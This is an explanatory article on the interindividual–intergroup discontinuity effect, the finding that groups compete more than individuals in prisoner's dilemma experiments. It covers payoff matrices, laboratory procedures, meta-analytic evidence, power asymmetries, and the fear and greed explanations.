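# Why groups compete more than individuals: the interindividual–intergroup discontinuity effect

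## What is the discontinuity effect, and how is it measured?

The interindividual–intergroup discontinuity effect is the tendency of groups to compete with each other more than individuals do in the same situation. Social psychologists have found it in experiments that give both sides reasons to cooperate and to compete. They have studied it mostly with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side earns more by competing whatever the other does, yet both earn less if both compete than if both cooperate. Experimenters have individuals play against individuals and groups play the same game against groups, then measure the effect as the difference in how often each competes. The effect is a difference in averages; many groups cooperate, and a fair number of individuals compete.

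### The name and the research programme

The question of how groups differ morally from individuals is older than the experiments. Gustave Le Bon wrote in 1895 that crowds are too impulsive to be moral in the ordinary sense, though capable of great self-sacrifice. William McDougall argued in *The Group Mind* (1920) that a "group spirit" brings members' selfish and altruistic impulses into harmony. Floyd Allport attacked the idea of a group mind in 1924, arguing that only individuals think and act, and social psychologists largely dropped it. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr nevertheless held that a group is "more ruthless in the pursuit of its ends than the individual". *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) traces this line of thought as far back as Plato.

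Experimenters can count how often groups compete without deciding whether groups have minds. Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues at the University of North Carolina began doing this in the 1980s. John Thibaut, a social psychologist whose theory of interdependence provided the framework for the work, named the effect. According to Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, he called it a discontinuity because relations between groups are often hostile even though the people in them are otherwise friendly.

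Schopler, Insko and colleagues (1991) noted that the team had shown the effect in six separate studies, most of them in one standard format, and set out to vary that format. Summarizing the early results in a research grant abstract, Insko wrote that two people who interact repeatedly typically cooperate at high rates, while two groups typically compete at high rates, even though mutual cooperation would leave them better off. *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), a later meta-analysis by Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, covers 130 comparisons between groups and individuals.

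The word "discontinuity" can also be taken more literally, as a jump in competition when each side grows from one person to two. Loterre's *discontinuity effect*, an entry in a French scientific thesaurus, reproduces a passage from the *Encyclopedia of Social Psychology* on how competition changes with group size. Competition differs a great deal between one-on-one and two-on-two interactions, somewhat less between two-on-two and three-on-three, and hardly at all after that. The passage relies on unpublished research, but Thibaut's sense of the word does not depend on this finding.

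### The prisoner's dilemma and its payoffs

Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S. Each side earns R when both cooperate and P when both compete. If only one side competes, it earns T and the other earns S. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S.

Wildschut and Insko describe the matrix in their experiment through its averages. A player's credits average 70 over the two cells in which the other player cooperates and 30 over the two in which the other competes. They average 40 when the player cooperates, 60 when the player competes, and 50 along each diagonal. Doubling the averages gives R + T = 140, T + P = 120 and R + P = 100, so T = 80, R = 60 and P = 40. Since S + P = 60, S = 20.

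| | B cooperates | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A earns 60 (R), B earns 60 (R) | A earns 20 (S), B earns 80 (T) |
| **A competes** | A earns 80 (T), B earns 20 (S) | A earns 40 (P), B earns 40 (P) |

Whatever B does, A earns 20 credits more by competing than by cooperating, and B earns 40 fewer. Together the two sides earn 120 credits if both cooperate, 100 if only one competes, and 80 if both compete.

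Researchers on the discontinuity effect distinguish two motives for competing. *Fear* means competing to protect oneself because one expects the other side to compete. The payoff at stake is P − S, here 40 − 20 = 20 credits, which is what a side saves by not being the lone cooperator. *Greed* means competing to gain from a side one expects to cooperate. The payoff at stake is T − R, here 80 − 60 = 20 credits. The larger either stake is, the more reason a side has to compete from that motive. The main dispute about the causes of the effect is which motive matters more. The gap between groups and individuals should be sensitive to P − S if groups compete mainly out of fear, and to T − R if they compete mainly out of greed. Because the two stakes are equal in this matrix, a competitive choice alone does not show which motive lay behind it.

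Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist and an early experimenter with the game, proposed a cooperation index, (R − P)/(T − S), to measure how far a matrix favours cooperation. The numerator is what each side gains when both cooperate instead of both competing, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst payoffs. For this matrix the index is (60 − 40)/(80 − 20) = 20/60, or 0.33. It equals one third because T − S is the sum of greed, fear and the gain from mutual cooperation, which are 20 credits each. In any prisoner's dilemma the index lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value should go with more cooperation. If R rose to 70 and P fell to 30 while T and S stayed the same, greed and fear would shrink to 10 credits each, the index would double to 0.67, and everyone should cooperate more.

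The payoffs alone can't produce a discontinuity effect, because groups and individuals face the same matrix. If all players cared only about their own credits in a single round, they would all compete, whatever they expected the other side to do, because competing earns 20 more credits than cooperating in both columns. Fear affects only players who would cooperate if they could count on the other side to do the same. The effect must therefore come from something players bring to the matrix, such as trust, a sense of fairness, or a wish to win.

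Psychologists call the wish to earn more than the other side concern with relative gain, or MaxRel. It differs from the wish to earn as much as possible. Competing against a cooperator turns a tie at 60 credits into a lead of 60, and competing against a competitor turns a deficit of 60 into a tie at 40. In both cases, competing improves a side's relative position by 60 credits, three times what it adds to the side's own earnings. Wildschut and Insko count concern with winning as a kind of greed, which is reasonable because both motives lead a side to exploit a cooperator. But if competing reduced a side's own earnings, a side that cared only about its lead would still compete, while one that cared only about its earnings would not.

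### What happens in a laboratory session

In the standard format, an intergroup session needs six people, three to a side, and an interindividual session needs two. Each group sits in its own room, studies the matrix and discusses what to do. The two sides then meet briefly and return to their rooms, where each group agrees on a single choice. An individual goes through the same steps alone. The sides may play one round or several against the same opponent.

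Experimenters try to keep the wording neutral and the rules clear. Wildschut and Insko labelled the choices X and Y and kept the words "game" and "player" out of the instructions to avoid framing the interaction as a contest. They worked through all four combinations of choices with their participants, gave them a short quiz and corrected any mistakes. Without these checks, a difference between groups and individuals might only mean that three people had understood the matrix better than one.

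Later experiments have often used a simpler format. Wildschut and colleagues worked with 236 female students at the University of Southampton, in a laboratory with three cubicles along each of two opposite sides. In the group condition, the cubicles were labelled A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, and the experimenters told the students that those on the same side formed a group. In the individual condition, the cubicles were simply numbered and nobody mentioned groups. Each student thought about the matrix alone for one minute, talked for another minute over an audio-visual link with the person in the opposite cubicle, and then had one more minute to write down a choice. Group members never conferred, and each faced one opponent, as the individuals did. The main difference was that individuals expected to keep what they earned, while the three members of a group expected to share their earnings equally.

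In a study with 398 participants, Wildschut and Insko told students in the group condition that they belonged to a group of about ten people and that a majority vote would determine the group's choice. The students never met their fellow members or the other side. They had one minute to think and then circled X or Y, and the experimenter never tallied the votes. Strictly speaking, this version measures how people vote when they believe they are part of a group.

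Researchers simplify the procedure in these ways to get more independent observations from the same number of participants. When three people agree on one choice, they provide only one observation. When opponents talk to each other before choosing, they influence each other's choices, so the two sides no longer count as separate observations. Wildschut and colleagues therefore treated each pair of opponents as the unit of analysis, with a score of 0 if both cooperated, 0.5 if one competed and 1 if both did. A single round without any contact lets the researcher count every participant separately, but it leaves out the discussion and the meeting that make a laboratory group resemble a real one.

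In an early study, *Individual-group discontinuity* (1988), Insko, Hoyle and colleagues looked for the conditions under which two sets of three separate individuals would compete as two groups of three do. They paid particular attention to a rule requiring consensus. A consensus or voting rule creates *procedural interdependence*, which means that it turns the members' preferences into one group choice. Wildschut and Insko report that the effect is larger where procedural interdependence is present, which is why they announced a majority vote even though they did not intend to count the votes. Shared consequences also matter. In Insko, Wildschut and Cohen's *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), two three-person sets competed more when the members of each set shared a common fate, but the experiments gave no consistent sign that sitting close together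 or being similar made a difference.

Differences in pay could also explain a gap between groups and individuals. If a group of three had to divide 60 credits, each member would get 20, and the gap might be due only to these lower stakes. Wildschut and Insko avoided this by telling group members that the matrix showed what each of them would earn. The equal sharing in the cubicle experiment also keeps average pay per person the same, but two thirds of what a member's competitive choice earns goes to the other two members, so competing is partly a way to help one's own group.

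Finally, participants answer questions about what they expected and why they chose as they did. Before the choice, Wildschut and Insko asked for nine ratings of the other side on scales such as "trustworthy" to "untrustworthy". After the choice, but before anyone learned what the other side had done, participants rated ten possible reasons for it, two for each of five motives:

- maximising one's own earnings (MaxOwn), which in this matrix always favours competing;
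- earning more than the other side (MaxRel), which favours competing more strongly;
- distrust of the other side, or fear;
- maximising the two sides' joint earnings (MaxJoint), which always favours cooperating;
- minimising the difference between the sides (MinDif), which favours doing whatever one expects the other side to do.

Arguments about why groups compete rely heavily on these ratings, but some are more reliable than others. The two items on joint earnings agreed very closely, with a reliability of 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. The two items on fear had a reliability of only 0.66, the lowest of the five, and noise in a measure tends to make whatever it measures look less important than it is. Participants gave their ratings after making their choice but before learning the result, so they could not adjust their reasons to the result, but they may have looked for a respectable way to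 explain their choice.

### Three designs that are easy to confuse

Researchers use "group behaviour" for several kinds of experiment, and a result from one may not hold in another. In its original sense, the discontinuity effect concerns groups that make *one joint choice*, by discussion, consensus or vote, when they face another group. Researchers compare these groups with individuals who choose for themselves when they face other individuals. The cubicle experiment belongs in the same category even though its group members chose individually, because each side of every interaction still chose whether to cooperate or compete with an opponent across the room.

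This comparison changes both who is choosing and whom they face. Pairing an individual with a group helps to separate the two. In *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions*, McGlynn and Harding (2009) had individuals play ten rounds against either another individual or a group of two to eight people, with 487 student volunteers in all. Interactions between two individuals were more cooperative than those between an individual and a group, so having a group on just one side is apparently enough to make a difference.

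In another kind of experiment, *a representative chooses for the group*, so one person's decision affects several people. The economists Cooper and Kagel (2022), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in IRPD Games*, included such a condition in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Participants played in fixed pairs, but one partner made all the decisions and the other stayed silent. These deciders behaved much like individuals playing for themselves, and Cooper and Kagel conclude that the difference between teams and individuals came largely from talking and deciding together. However, this condition leaves out the pressure on a delegate who must defend the choice to the group, so the result doesn't show that representatives in general behave like individuals.

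The remaining design comes from the psychologist Gary Bornstein, who studied contests in which *each member decides whether to contribute* to their own side's effort. Contributing costs the member money, helps everyone on their side and harms the other side. Each member does best by keeping the money and letting the others pay, each group does best if all its members contribute, and the two groups together do best if nobody does. The main question in these games is therefore how a group gets its members to contribute. Weisel and Zultan describe a good deal of evidence that a shared identity helps with this kind of problem. Bornstein and Ben-Yossef found in 1994 that members contributed markedly more when there was a rival group than in an equivalent dilemma without one.

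That result, in which conflict between groups makes people more cooperative, only appears to contradict the discontinuity effect, because "cooperative" means something different in each case. Contributing in Bornstein's game is cooperating with one's own group, but it also hurts the other group, which would count as competing in the prisoner's dilemma between groups.

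## How large is the effect, and where has it been found?

The broadest evidence on the size of the effect is still the 2003 meta-analysis by Wildschut and colleagues, which statistically summarized the experiments available at the time. Across its 130 comparisons, groups generally competed more than individuals. By Wildschut and Insko's count, those comparisons come from only 48 experiments. Comparisons from the same experiment share a laboratory, a procedure and a pool of students, so anything in the procedure that inflates one probably inflates the others. The 130 comparisons are therefore weaker evidence than 130 separate experiments would be.

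### What makes the gap larger or smaller

Wildschut and colleagues found four features of an experiment that were each related to the size of the gap after accounting for the other three.

*How the opponent behaves.* The gap between groups and individuals was larger when the opponent chose freely, or when the experimenter made the opponent cooperate, than when the experimenter made the opponent reciprocate. A reciprocating opponent answers cooperation with cooperation and competition with competition, so trying to exploit it tends to backfire and trusting it is fairly safe. An opponent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, and groups exploited it more than individuals did.

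*Whether the group decides jointly.* The gap was larger when members made one decision together than when each member decided individually.

The gap was larger when participants could communicate without restriction than when they couldn't. Because the gap is the difference between how often groups and individuals compete, it can grow if talking makes individuals much more cooperative and groups only slightly more so. The result therefore doesn't imply that talking makes groups hostile.

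*How severe the conflict of interest is.* The gap was larger when the payoffs set the two sides more sharply against each other.

The team chose these four features because they expected the effect to come from greater fear and greed between groups, and all four results matched that prediction. This supports their view somewhat, but nobody assigned the features to experiments at random. Laboratories that let participants talk may also have used longer sessions or different payoffs, and a meta-analysis can adjust only for recorded differences.

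The four features also limit how much we can learn from an average effect size, because any average depends on which procedures researchers used. The gap between groups and individuals varies widely across experiments. In the cubicle experiment, Wildschut and colleagues found a gap of 9 percentage points when students' choices stayed private (26% competed in groups, 17% as individuals) and 36 points when students expected to discuss their choices with the people on their side (50% and 14%). In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther found a gap of 48 points in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but individuals competed more than groups when the payoffs were uncertain.

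The size of the effect also depends on whether one side or both sides are groups. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* compares an individual against an individual, a group against an individual, an individual against a group, and a group against a group. Competitive choices were least common between two individuals and most common between two groups. The two mixed pairings fell in between and did not differ significantly from each other. Being in a group and facing a group therefore each seem to increase competition, and the standard comparison measures their combined effect.

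### An experiment with equal and unequal power

The two sides in a real conflict rarely have equal power, but most experiments on the discontinuity effect give them identical payoffs. Wildschut and Insko describe a 1991 experiment in which Schopler and colleagues tested an extreme imbalance. The powerful side earned 42 by competing and 33 by cooperating, whatever the weaker side did. Its choice also decided whether the weaker side averaged 22.5 or 52.5. Groups again competed more than individuals, and the gap did not differ significantly from the one under equal power. This is informative because the powerful side had nothing to fear from the weaker side. But the team analysed only the powerful side's choices, and such one-sided power is rare outside a laboratory.

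Wildschut and Insko therefore gave both sides some power. In their equal-power matrix, which is the one set out earlier, each side's choice changes the other side's earnings by 40 credits and its own by 20. They added two unequal matrices:

- In one, the stronger side could still change the weaker side's earnings by 40, but the weaker side could change the stronger side's by only 20. Each side's choice changed its own earnings by 20.
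- In the other, each side could change the other's earnings by 40, but the stronger side's choice changed its own earnings by 40 and the weaker side's choice changed its own by 20.

In all three matrices, competing gave each player a higher payoff than cooperating. The experimenters randomly assigned the 398 students to act as individuals or as group members, and to one of five positions: equal power, or the stronger or weaker position in one of the two unequal matrices.

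Overall, 74% of group members competed, compared with 63% of individuals. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .042). If the two conditions were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point difference runs from roughly 2 to 20 points, so the effect could be trivial or substantial.

The results for the five positions are more revealing than the overall average. The last column shows how much more a participant would gain if both sides cooperated than if both competed, based on the payoffs described above.

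| Participant's position | Individuals competing | Groups competing | Gap in points | Gain from mutual cooperation (R − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 43% | 69% | 26 | 20 credits |
| Less control over the other side's earnings | 65% | 68% | 3 | 20 credits |
| More control over the other side's earnings | 84% | 87% | 3 | 0 credits |
| Less control over own earnings | 54% | 74% | 20 | 20 credits |
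| More control over own earnings | 74% | 75% | 1 | 0 credits |

The equal-power row corresponds to the usual experiment, and its 26-point gap makes mutual cooperation much less likely between groups than between individuals. If we pair participants at random and their choices are independent, two individuals both cooperate with probability 0.57 × 0.57, or about 32%, and two groups with probability 0.31 × 0.31, or about 10%.

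| Outcome of a pairing | Two individuals | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 32% | 10% |
| One competes | 49% | 43% |
| Both compete | 18% | 48% |

Mutual cooperation becomes about a third as common, and mutual competition more than twice as common. With these payoffs, average earnings per person fall by only about a tenth, from 51.4 credits to 46.2, because a side that competes against a cooperator still does well.

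This calculation treats each member's vote as if it were the group's choice. If the experimenters had let the majority decide, the difference would probably have been larger. If nine members vote independently, each with a 69% chance of voting to compete, the majority will vote to compete about 89% of the time, and two such groups will both cooperate only about 1% of the time. Majority voting exaggerates whichever way the members already lean. If each member had the individuals' 43% chance of voting to compete, the group would compete only about 33% of the time. A moderate change in members' preferences can therefore greatly change how often groups compete.

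#### Why did powerful players compete more?

In the unequal matrices, 80% of participants in the stronger position competed, compared with 65% in the weaker one. Wildschut and Insko attribute this difference to greed. Stronger players gave higher ratings to wanting to out-earn the other side (4.52 versus 4.15 on a seven-point scale), but stronger and weaker players did not differ significantly in distrust.

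The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. When both sides cooperate instead of both competing, each side gains what the other's cooperation is worth to it and loses what it would have earned by competing. Under equal power, the net gain is 40 − 20 = 20 credits. For the stronger side, it is 20 − 20 = 0 in one unequal matrix and 40 − 40 = 0 in the other. The stronger side was therefore not strictly in a prisoner's dilemma. It earned the same from mutual competition as from mutual cooperation, so even a player who fully trusted the other side had no selfish reason to prefer cooperating. The weaker side still stood to gain 20 credits, as under equal power, and weaker players did not compete significantly more than equal-power players. Powerful players may well be greedier, but this experiment can't show whether they competed out of greed or because mutual cooperation would have earned them nothing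 extra.

#### Does the effect hold when power is unequal?

In the table, the gap was 26 points under equal power and averaged about 7 points across the four unequal positions. Wildschut and Insko conclude that the effect is general, because the gap did not differ significantly between equal and unequal power (p = .15 in the most focused test). I think the table supports a weaker conclusion, because an experiment with about 40 people in each cell was too small to distinguish a constant gap from one that shrinks when power is unequal. Assuming equal numbers in each position, the margin of error on the 7-point average is about 10 points, so the unequal-power results alone don't establish whether there is an effect.

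Wildschut and Insko acknowledge that they may have missed a small difference of this kind, but give two reasons to doubt it. Their experiment was larger than all but one of the 48 in the meta-analysis, and their questionnaires did not show the same pattern. The second reason is the better one. If groups really differed more from individuals under equal power, one might expect their distrust to differ more there too. But groups and individuals had similar expectations of the other side under equal power, and groups were clearly more suspicious only when power was unequal. This defence is awkward, though, because the gap in competing was largest under equal power, where there was no gap in suspicion, so the groups' expectations did not track their choices.

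#### Concern with relative gain

Of the five motives in the questionnaire, only concern with relative gain followed the same pattern as competition. It was higher in groups than in individuals, higher under unequal power, and higher among stronger players than weaker ones. Wildschut and Insko therefore ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference between groups and individuals passed through this motive. The indirect effect was 0.057, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.035 to 0.079. Since individuals were coded as −1 and groups as +1, the estimated difference between them is twice that, or about 0.11. In this model, group members' greater wish to come out ahead accounts for essentially the whole 11-point gap.

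The analysis is correlational, however, and the students rated their motives only after choosing. The wish to maximise one's own earnings was also stronger in groups, and it correlated more closely with competing (r = .51) than concern with relative gain did (r = .43). Wildschut and Insko call the evidence suggestive. They preferred concern with relative gain because it also matched the differences in power, though the missing gain from mutual cooperation may partly explain that pattern.

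### Other games and other degrees of conflict

The effect doesn't seem to depend on presenting the game as an abstract table of payoffs. In *When groups are more competitive than individuals*, Schopler, Insko and colleagues (2001) replaced the table with a task in which participants made folded-paper products. The rules for exchanging the products created the same mixture of common and conflicting interests as the prisoner's dilemma. The gap between groups and individuals did not differ significantly from the one the team found with a payoff table alone.

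Groups have also been tougher than individuals in bargaining experiments. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the responder has no say. Wildschut and Insko cite studies of both games in which proposers demanded a larger share when groups faced groups than when individuals faced individuals. The dictator game is clearer evidence because a dictator doesn't risk rejection, whereas an ultimatum proposer who asks for more may have judged better how little a responder will accept. Gong and colleagues also cite a trust game in which people trusted less as representatives of three-person groups than when they decided only for themselves.

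#### How far interests conflict

In the same 2001 article, Schopler and colleagues report a separate experiment on how opposed the two sides' interests must be for the effect to appear. They used Thibaut and Harold Kelley's concept of noncorrespondence of outcomes, the extent to which results that are good for one side are bad for the other.

A simple way to measure correspondence is to correlate the two sides' earnings across the four cells of a matrix. A correlation of +1 means that their interests coincide, and −1 means that whatever one side gains the other loses. In the matrix with payoffs of 80, 60, 40 and 20, the correlation is −0.8, so the sides' interests conflict sharply even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual competition. Raising R to 70 and lowering P to 30, the same change that doubled Rapoport's cooperation index, brings the correlation to about −0.38.

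The effect should arguably disappear when the two sides' interests coincide completely or are completely opposed. If interests coincide, neither side can gain by competing, so groups and individuals should both cooperate. If interests are opposed, cooperating produces no joint gain, so both should compete. By this argument, groups and individuals could differ only when interests partly conflict, which gives people reasons both to cooperate and to compete.

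The experiment supports half of this argument. As the conflict of interest increased, groups competed more and individuals did not, so the gap was smallest where interests were most closely aligned. But the gap did not close again as conflict became more severe. There is even some evidence of an effect where interests are most opposed. In their accountability paper, Wildschut and colleagues review the evidence for the effect's generality and include a negotiation task in which the two sides divided a fixed total. This finding may not contradict the argument, because negotiators who divide a fixed total usually still share an interest in reaching an agreement and can negotiate more or less aggressively. Neither is true of players in a two-choice game with strictly opposed payoffs.

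In the experiment, the severity of the conflict also affected competition more in groups of women than in groups of men. All 236 students in the Southampton cubicle experiment and 324 of the 398 in the Southampton power experiment were women, so the size of the effect may be different in groups of men or mixed groups.

#### Games that reward taking turns

Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, compared the prisoner's dilemma with three games in which the sides' interests are more closely aligned. In Chicken, mutual competition is the worst outcome for both sides, so a side that expects the other to compete does better by giving way. In Leader and Battle of the Sexes, both sides do best by coordinating on an outcome that favours one of them, and they can share the benefit by taking turns.

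The team found a significant effect in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken but not in Leader or Battle of the Sexes, where groups took turns much as individuals did. Participants there still saw themselves as two groups, so thinking in terms of "us" and "them" was not enough to make them compete more. In a second experiment, the team cut the payoff for mutual competition in Chicken to a very low level, and the effect disappeared. Wolf and colleagues conclude that groups care about their relative standing even when interests largely coincide, but do not pursue it when doing so would hurt them too much.

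In these results, groups seem to compete more when competing might put them ahead without losing too much, but they can coordinate well when doing so clearly earns them more. This makes it hard to describe the effect as a general hostility between groups.

#### Uncertain payoffs

In the experiments described so far, participants knew exactly what each combination of choices would pay. Gong and colleagues changed this in a study of 202 people, mostly students, in which individuals played individuals or three-person groups played three-person groups. Every participant played several ten-round series, changing opponents between series. Groups decided unanimously or by majority vote, and the exchange rate was set so that each member could earn as much as an individual.

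The uncertain game resembles a decision about security. Each side can invest to reduce its own risk of a large loss, which also reduces the other side's risk by a smaller amount. If both invest, the risk disappears, so investing counts as cooperating. The certain version replaced the chance of a loss in each cell with the average loss, so the two versions had the same average payoffs.

Groups were 48 percentage points less likely than individuals to cooperate in the certain version, but 31 points more likely in the uncertain version. Uncertainty lowered individuals' probability of cooperating by 55 points and raised groups' by 24. About 70% of the 79-point swing therefore reflects individuals who stopped investing when the loss was only a possibility.

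Gong and colleagues suggest two reasons why groups cooperated more under uncertainty. Members may want to avoid the guilt and blame of exposing their teammates to a loss, and they may feel pressure to conform to a norm. Gong and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and cooperating in their game also protects against loss, so a group that invests may only be protecting itself. This makes the reversal less surprising, but it still matters because the cooperative choice is often also the safer one outside the laboratory. In those cases, results from games whose payoffs are certain may be a poor guide even to whether groups or individuals cooperate more.

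### Daily life and other countries

There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. Wildschut and Insko cite 1996 diary studies by Pemberton, Insko and Schopler that found the same difference in people's records of their everyday interactions. These studies are valuable because they didn't use payoff matrices or artificial groups, but the situations in them weren't held constant. If people mostly meet other groups at contests such as sports matches, and mostly meet individuals over lunch, their diaries will contain more competition between groups even if being in a group changes nothing. The diaries show that encounters between groups are more competitive in everyday life, but not that groups compete more than individuals in the same situation.

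Most laboratory participants have been American, but Wildschut and Insko also cite experiments with Dutch participants and work by Takemura and Yuki (2007) with Japanese participants. Psychologists usually class the United States and the Netherlands as individualistic cultures and Japan as a collectivistic one, so the Japanese result suggests that the effect is not limited to individualistic societies. Still, results from one collectivistic country are limited evidence for a claim about people in general.

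### Samples and replication

The 2025 power experiment shares several weaknesses with the wider literature. Its participants were mostly white British women, and their average age was 19. Each made one choice, alone, as a member of a group they never met. Wildschut and Insko did not preregister the experiment, meaning they did not publicly commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting the data. They say they completed it before preregistration became common in social psychology. They have since made the data and analysis code public, so anyone can check their calculations, but not whether they would have chosen the same analysis in advance.

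The simple format may also have made the effect smaller. In the meta-analysis, gaps were larger with free communication and genuine joint decisions, and this experiment had neither. The 11-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much groups that meet and talk differ from individuals.

Sample size is a more general problem. Wildschut and Insko calculated that their experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 on a standard scale called *w*. The effect they found was about 0.10. If that is its true size, an exact repetition of the experiment would reach statistical significance only about 53% of the time. All but one of the 48 experiments in the meta-analysis had smaller samples. Those experiments could reliably detect large effects, which many of them may have been studying, since they used discussion and face-to-face meetings. But significant results from small experiments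 tend to overestimate the effect, and journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the average in a literature of this kind is probably too high.

Insko and Schopler ran many of the original experiments and also helped write the meta-analysis that summarised them. A team that knows its procedure makes fewer mistakes, but some unnoticed habit of the laboratory could contribute to the result. Experiments by other researchers are therefore especially valuable. Gong and colleagues, Takemura and Yuki, and McGlynn and Harding worked separately from the North Carolina team and also found more competition when groups were involved, at least when payoffs were certain. Economists' experiments with repeated play have produced less consistent results.

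There appears to be no preregistered replication of the basic effect, and none run by several laboratories at once with the same procedure. The number of participants needed may be part of the reason. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between 63% and 74%, an experiment needs about 370 independent choices in each condition. That means about 740 students if each simply casts a vote, as in the power experiment, or about 1,480 with real three-person groups, and more if the two sides talk before choosing. If the true gap is closer to the 26 points found under equal power, about 70 choices in each condition would be enough, which a single laboratory could manage.

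## Do groups compete out of fear or out of greed?

Groups and individuals face the same payoffs, so if groups compete more, being in a group must change people's expectations or wishes. The North Carolina team has long held that it changes both. In his grant abstract, Insko attributed the effect partly to groups' greater distrust of each other and partly to members' support for one another in acting selfishly. How much fear and greed each contribute matters because the remedies differ. Good evidence that the other side will cooperate should calm a frightened group, but it might tempt a greedy one to take advantage.

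### Fear of other groups

According to the fear explanation, people learn to think of groups as more competitive than individuals. Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues (2017), in *Coping with noise in social dilemmas*, add that people expect members of other groups to be more aggressive and deceitful. These beliefs make people suspicious of another group before it has done anything. A group that would be content with mutual cooperation may therefore compete to avoid being the only one that cooperates.

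Two groups that both prefer mutual cooperation will still compete if each is wrongly convinced that the other wants to exploit it. But a group only has reason to be afraid if it thinks the other side is greedy or also afraid.

If fear explains the effect, groups should expect less cooperation from their opponents than individuals do, even before either side has chosen. An individual who faces a group should also be wary, because the expectation is about the opponent. And groups should often avoid the encounter when they can do so safely.

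### How a group can make greed easier

The greed explanations assume that many people are tempted to exploit a cooperative opponent, but that something usually restrains them when they act alone. Wildschut and Insko list several ways a group might weaken that restraint.

According to the social support explanation, people who decide alone have nobody to tell them that exploiting a cooperator is all right. In a group, another member may say that taking the 80 credits is only sensible, and a choice that seemed shabby may then seem normal. If so, fellow members' advice should affect the choice, and a suggestion to compete should win support especially easily when the opponent is open to exploitation.

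The identifiability explanation is that group members can escape blame for competing. An individual's opponent knows who chose to compete, but when three people make a joint choice, the other side can't tell who argued for competing. Members should therefore compete less if the other side will learn how each of them voted, even if nothing else about the game changes.

In altruistic rationalisation, a group member can tell himself that he competed for his teammates' sake. He gets the extra credits too, but he doesn't have to think of them as his reason. This excuse is available only if teammates share the proceeds. Hiding the votes from the other side should make little difference, because he only has to convince himself.

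Altruistic rationalisation is easily confused with the in-group-favouring norm, under which members really do feel obliged to compete for their group. An experiment could separate the two by paying only the other members of the group. Members who felt obliged would still compete, but those using the group as an excuse would have no selfish gain to justify.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a safe way out

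In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, frightened groups and greedy groups both compete, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by their choices. To address this problem, Insko, Schopler, Hoyle, Dardis and Graetz (1990) added a third choice, withdrawal. A side that withdraws receives an intermediate payoff whatever its opponent does (Cohen and Insko, 2008, *War and Peace*).

To see why this helps, suppose that withdrawing from the familiar matrix pays 50 credits. The table gives one side's earnings.

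| Own choice | Other side cooperates | Other side competes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 60 | 20 |
| Compete | 80 | 40 |
| Withdraw | 50 | 50 |

A group that expects the other side to compete now does best by withdrawing, which earns 10 credits more than competing. A group that expects the other side to cooperate, and is willing to exploit it, still does best by competing. Withdrawing is therefore a sign of fear and competing a sign of greed.

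The payoffs also determine how much trust each choice requires. Let *q* be the probability that the other side cooperates, and ignore the possibility that it withdraws. Competing then earns 40 + 40*q* on average, and cooperating earns 20 + 40*q*. A group that cares only about its own earnings will compete if *q* is above 25% and withdraw if it is below. A group that refuses to exploit anyone will cooperate only if *q* is above 75%, and otherwise withdraw. In the ordinary game, such a group might have competed in self-defence, and its choice would have looked the same as an exploiter's.

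In the first of three experiments in a 1993 follow-up, *Further Evidence for Mediation by Fear and Greed*, Schopler, Insko and colleagues offered a safe alternative to competing. Groups still competed significantly more than individuals, which is good evidence for greed because these groups could have protected themselves without competing. The gap was smaller than usual, as one would expect if some groups normally compete out of fear. The evidence for fear is weaker, though, because Schopler and colleagues call the gap only "descriptively" smaller.

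The reduction doesn't measure fear's share of the effect, because the number of groups that withdraw depends on how much withdrawal pays. If withdrawal paid 45 credits in the example, a selfish group would compete whenever it saw more than a 12.5% chance that the other group would cooperate. If withdrawal paid 55, the group would compete only if that chance were above 37.5%. Groups with the same fears would therefore compete at different rates.

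A group might also compete to avoid earning less than its opponent, a motive that is not clearly fear or greed. If neither side withdraws, a side that competes never earns less than the other. A group that hates to be beaten might therefore compete even if it expected its opponent to compete and would earn more by withdrawing. Wildschut and Insko would class this concern with relative gain as greed, but a group that only wants to avoid losing is not trying to exploit anyone.

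### Advice from inside the group

The other two experiments in the 1993 follow-up tested social support. Schopler and colleagues trained people to pose as group members and always suggest the same choice, either cooperating or competing. After every round, the groups learned what the other side had done, so they could see whether they could exploit it.

By planting the advice, the experimenters could vary it independently of what the real members wanted. If they had only recorded what real members said, groups that talked more about competing might also have competed more simply because their members had already decided to compete.

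The team found a pattern consistent with the idea that group members readily back selfish suggestions when their opponent is vulnerable and the group would benefit immediately. This is a more specific claim than that groups are selfish, and it would help explain why the gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals is larger against an opponent that always cooperates than against one that reciprocates.

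A teammate who recommends competing offers moral support, but she may also point out that competing pays more or give the impression that everyone else has already decided. This makes it less certain how to interpret the effect of her recommendation. An experiment could separate these influences by having the teammate explain the payoffs without recommending anything, or approve of a choice only after the participant has proposed it.

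### Showing the other side who voted for what

Schopler, Insko and colleagues (1995), in *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity*, tested whether group members compete because the other group can't tell how each of them voted. In the game with a withdrawal option, members who expected the other group to learn how they had voted made fewer competitive choices and more cooperative ones than members who did not.

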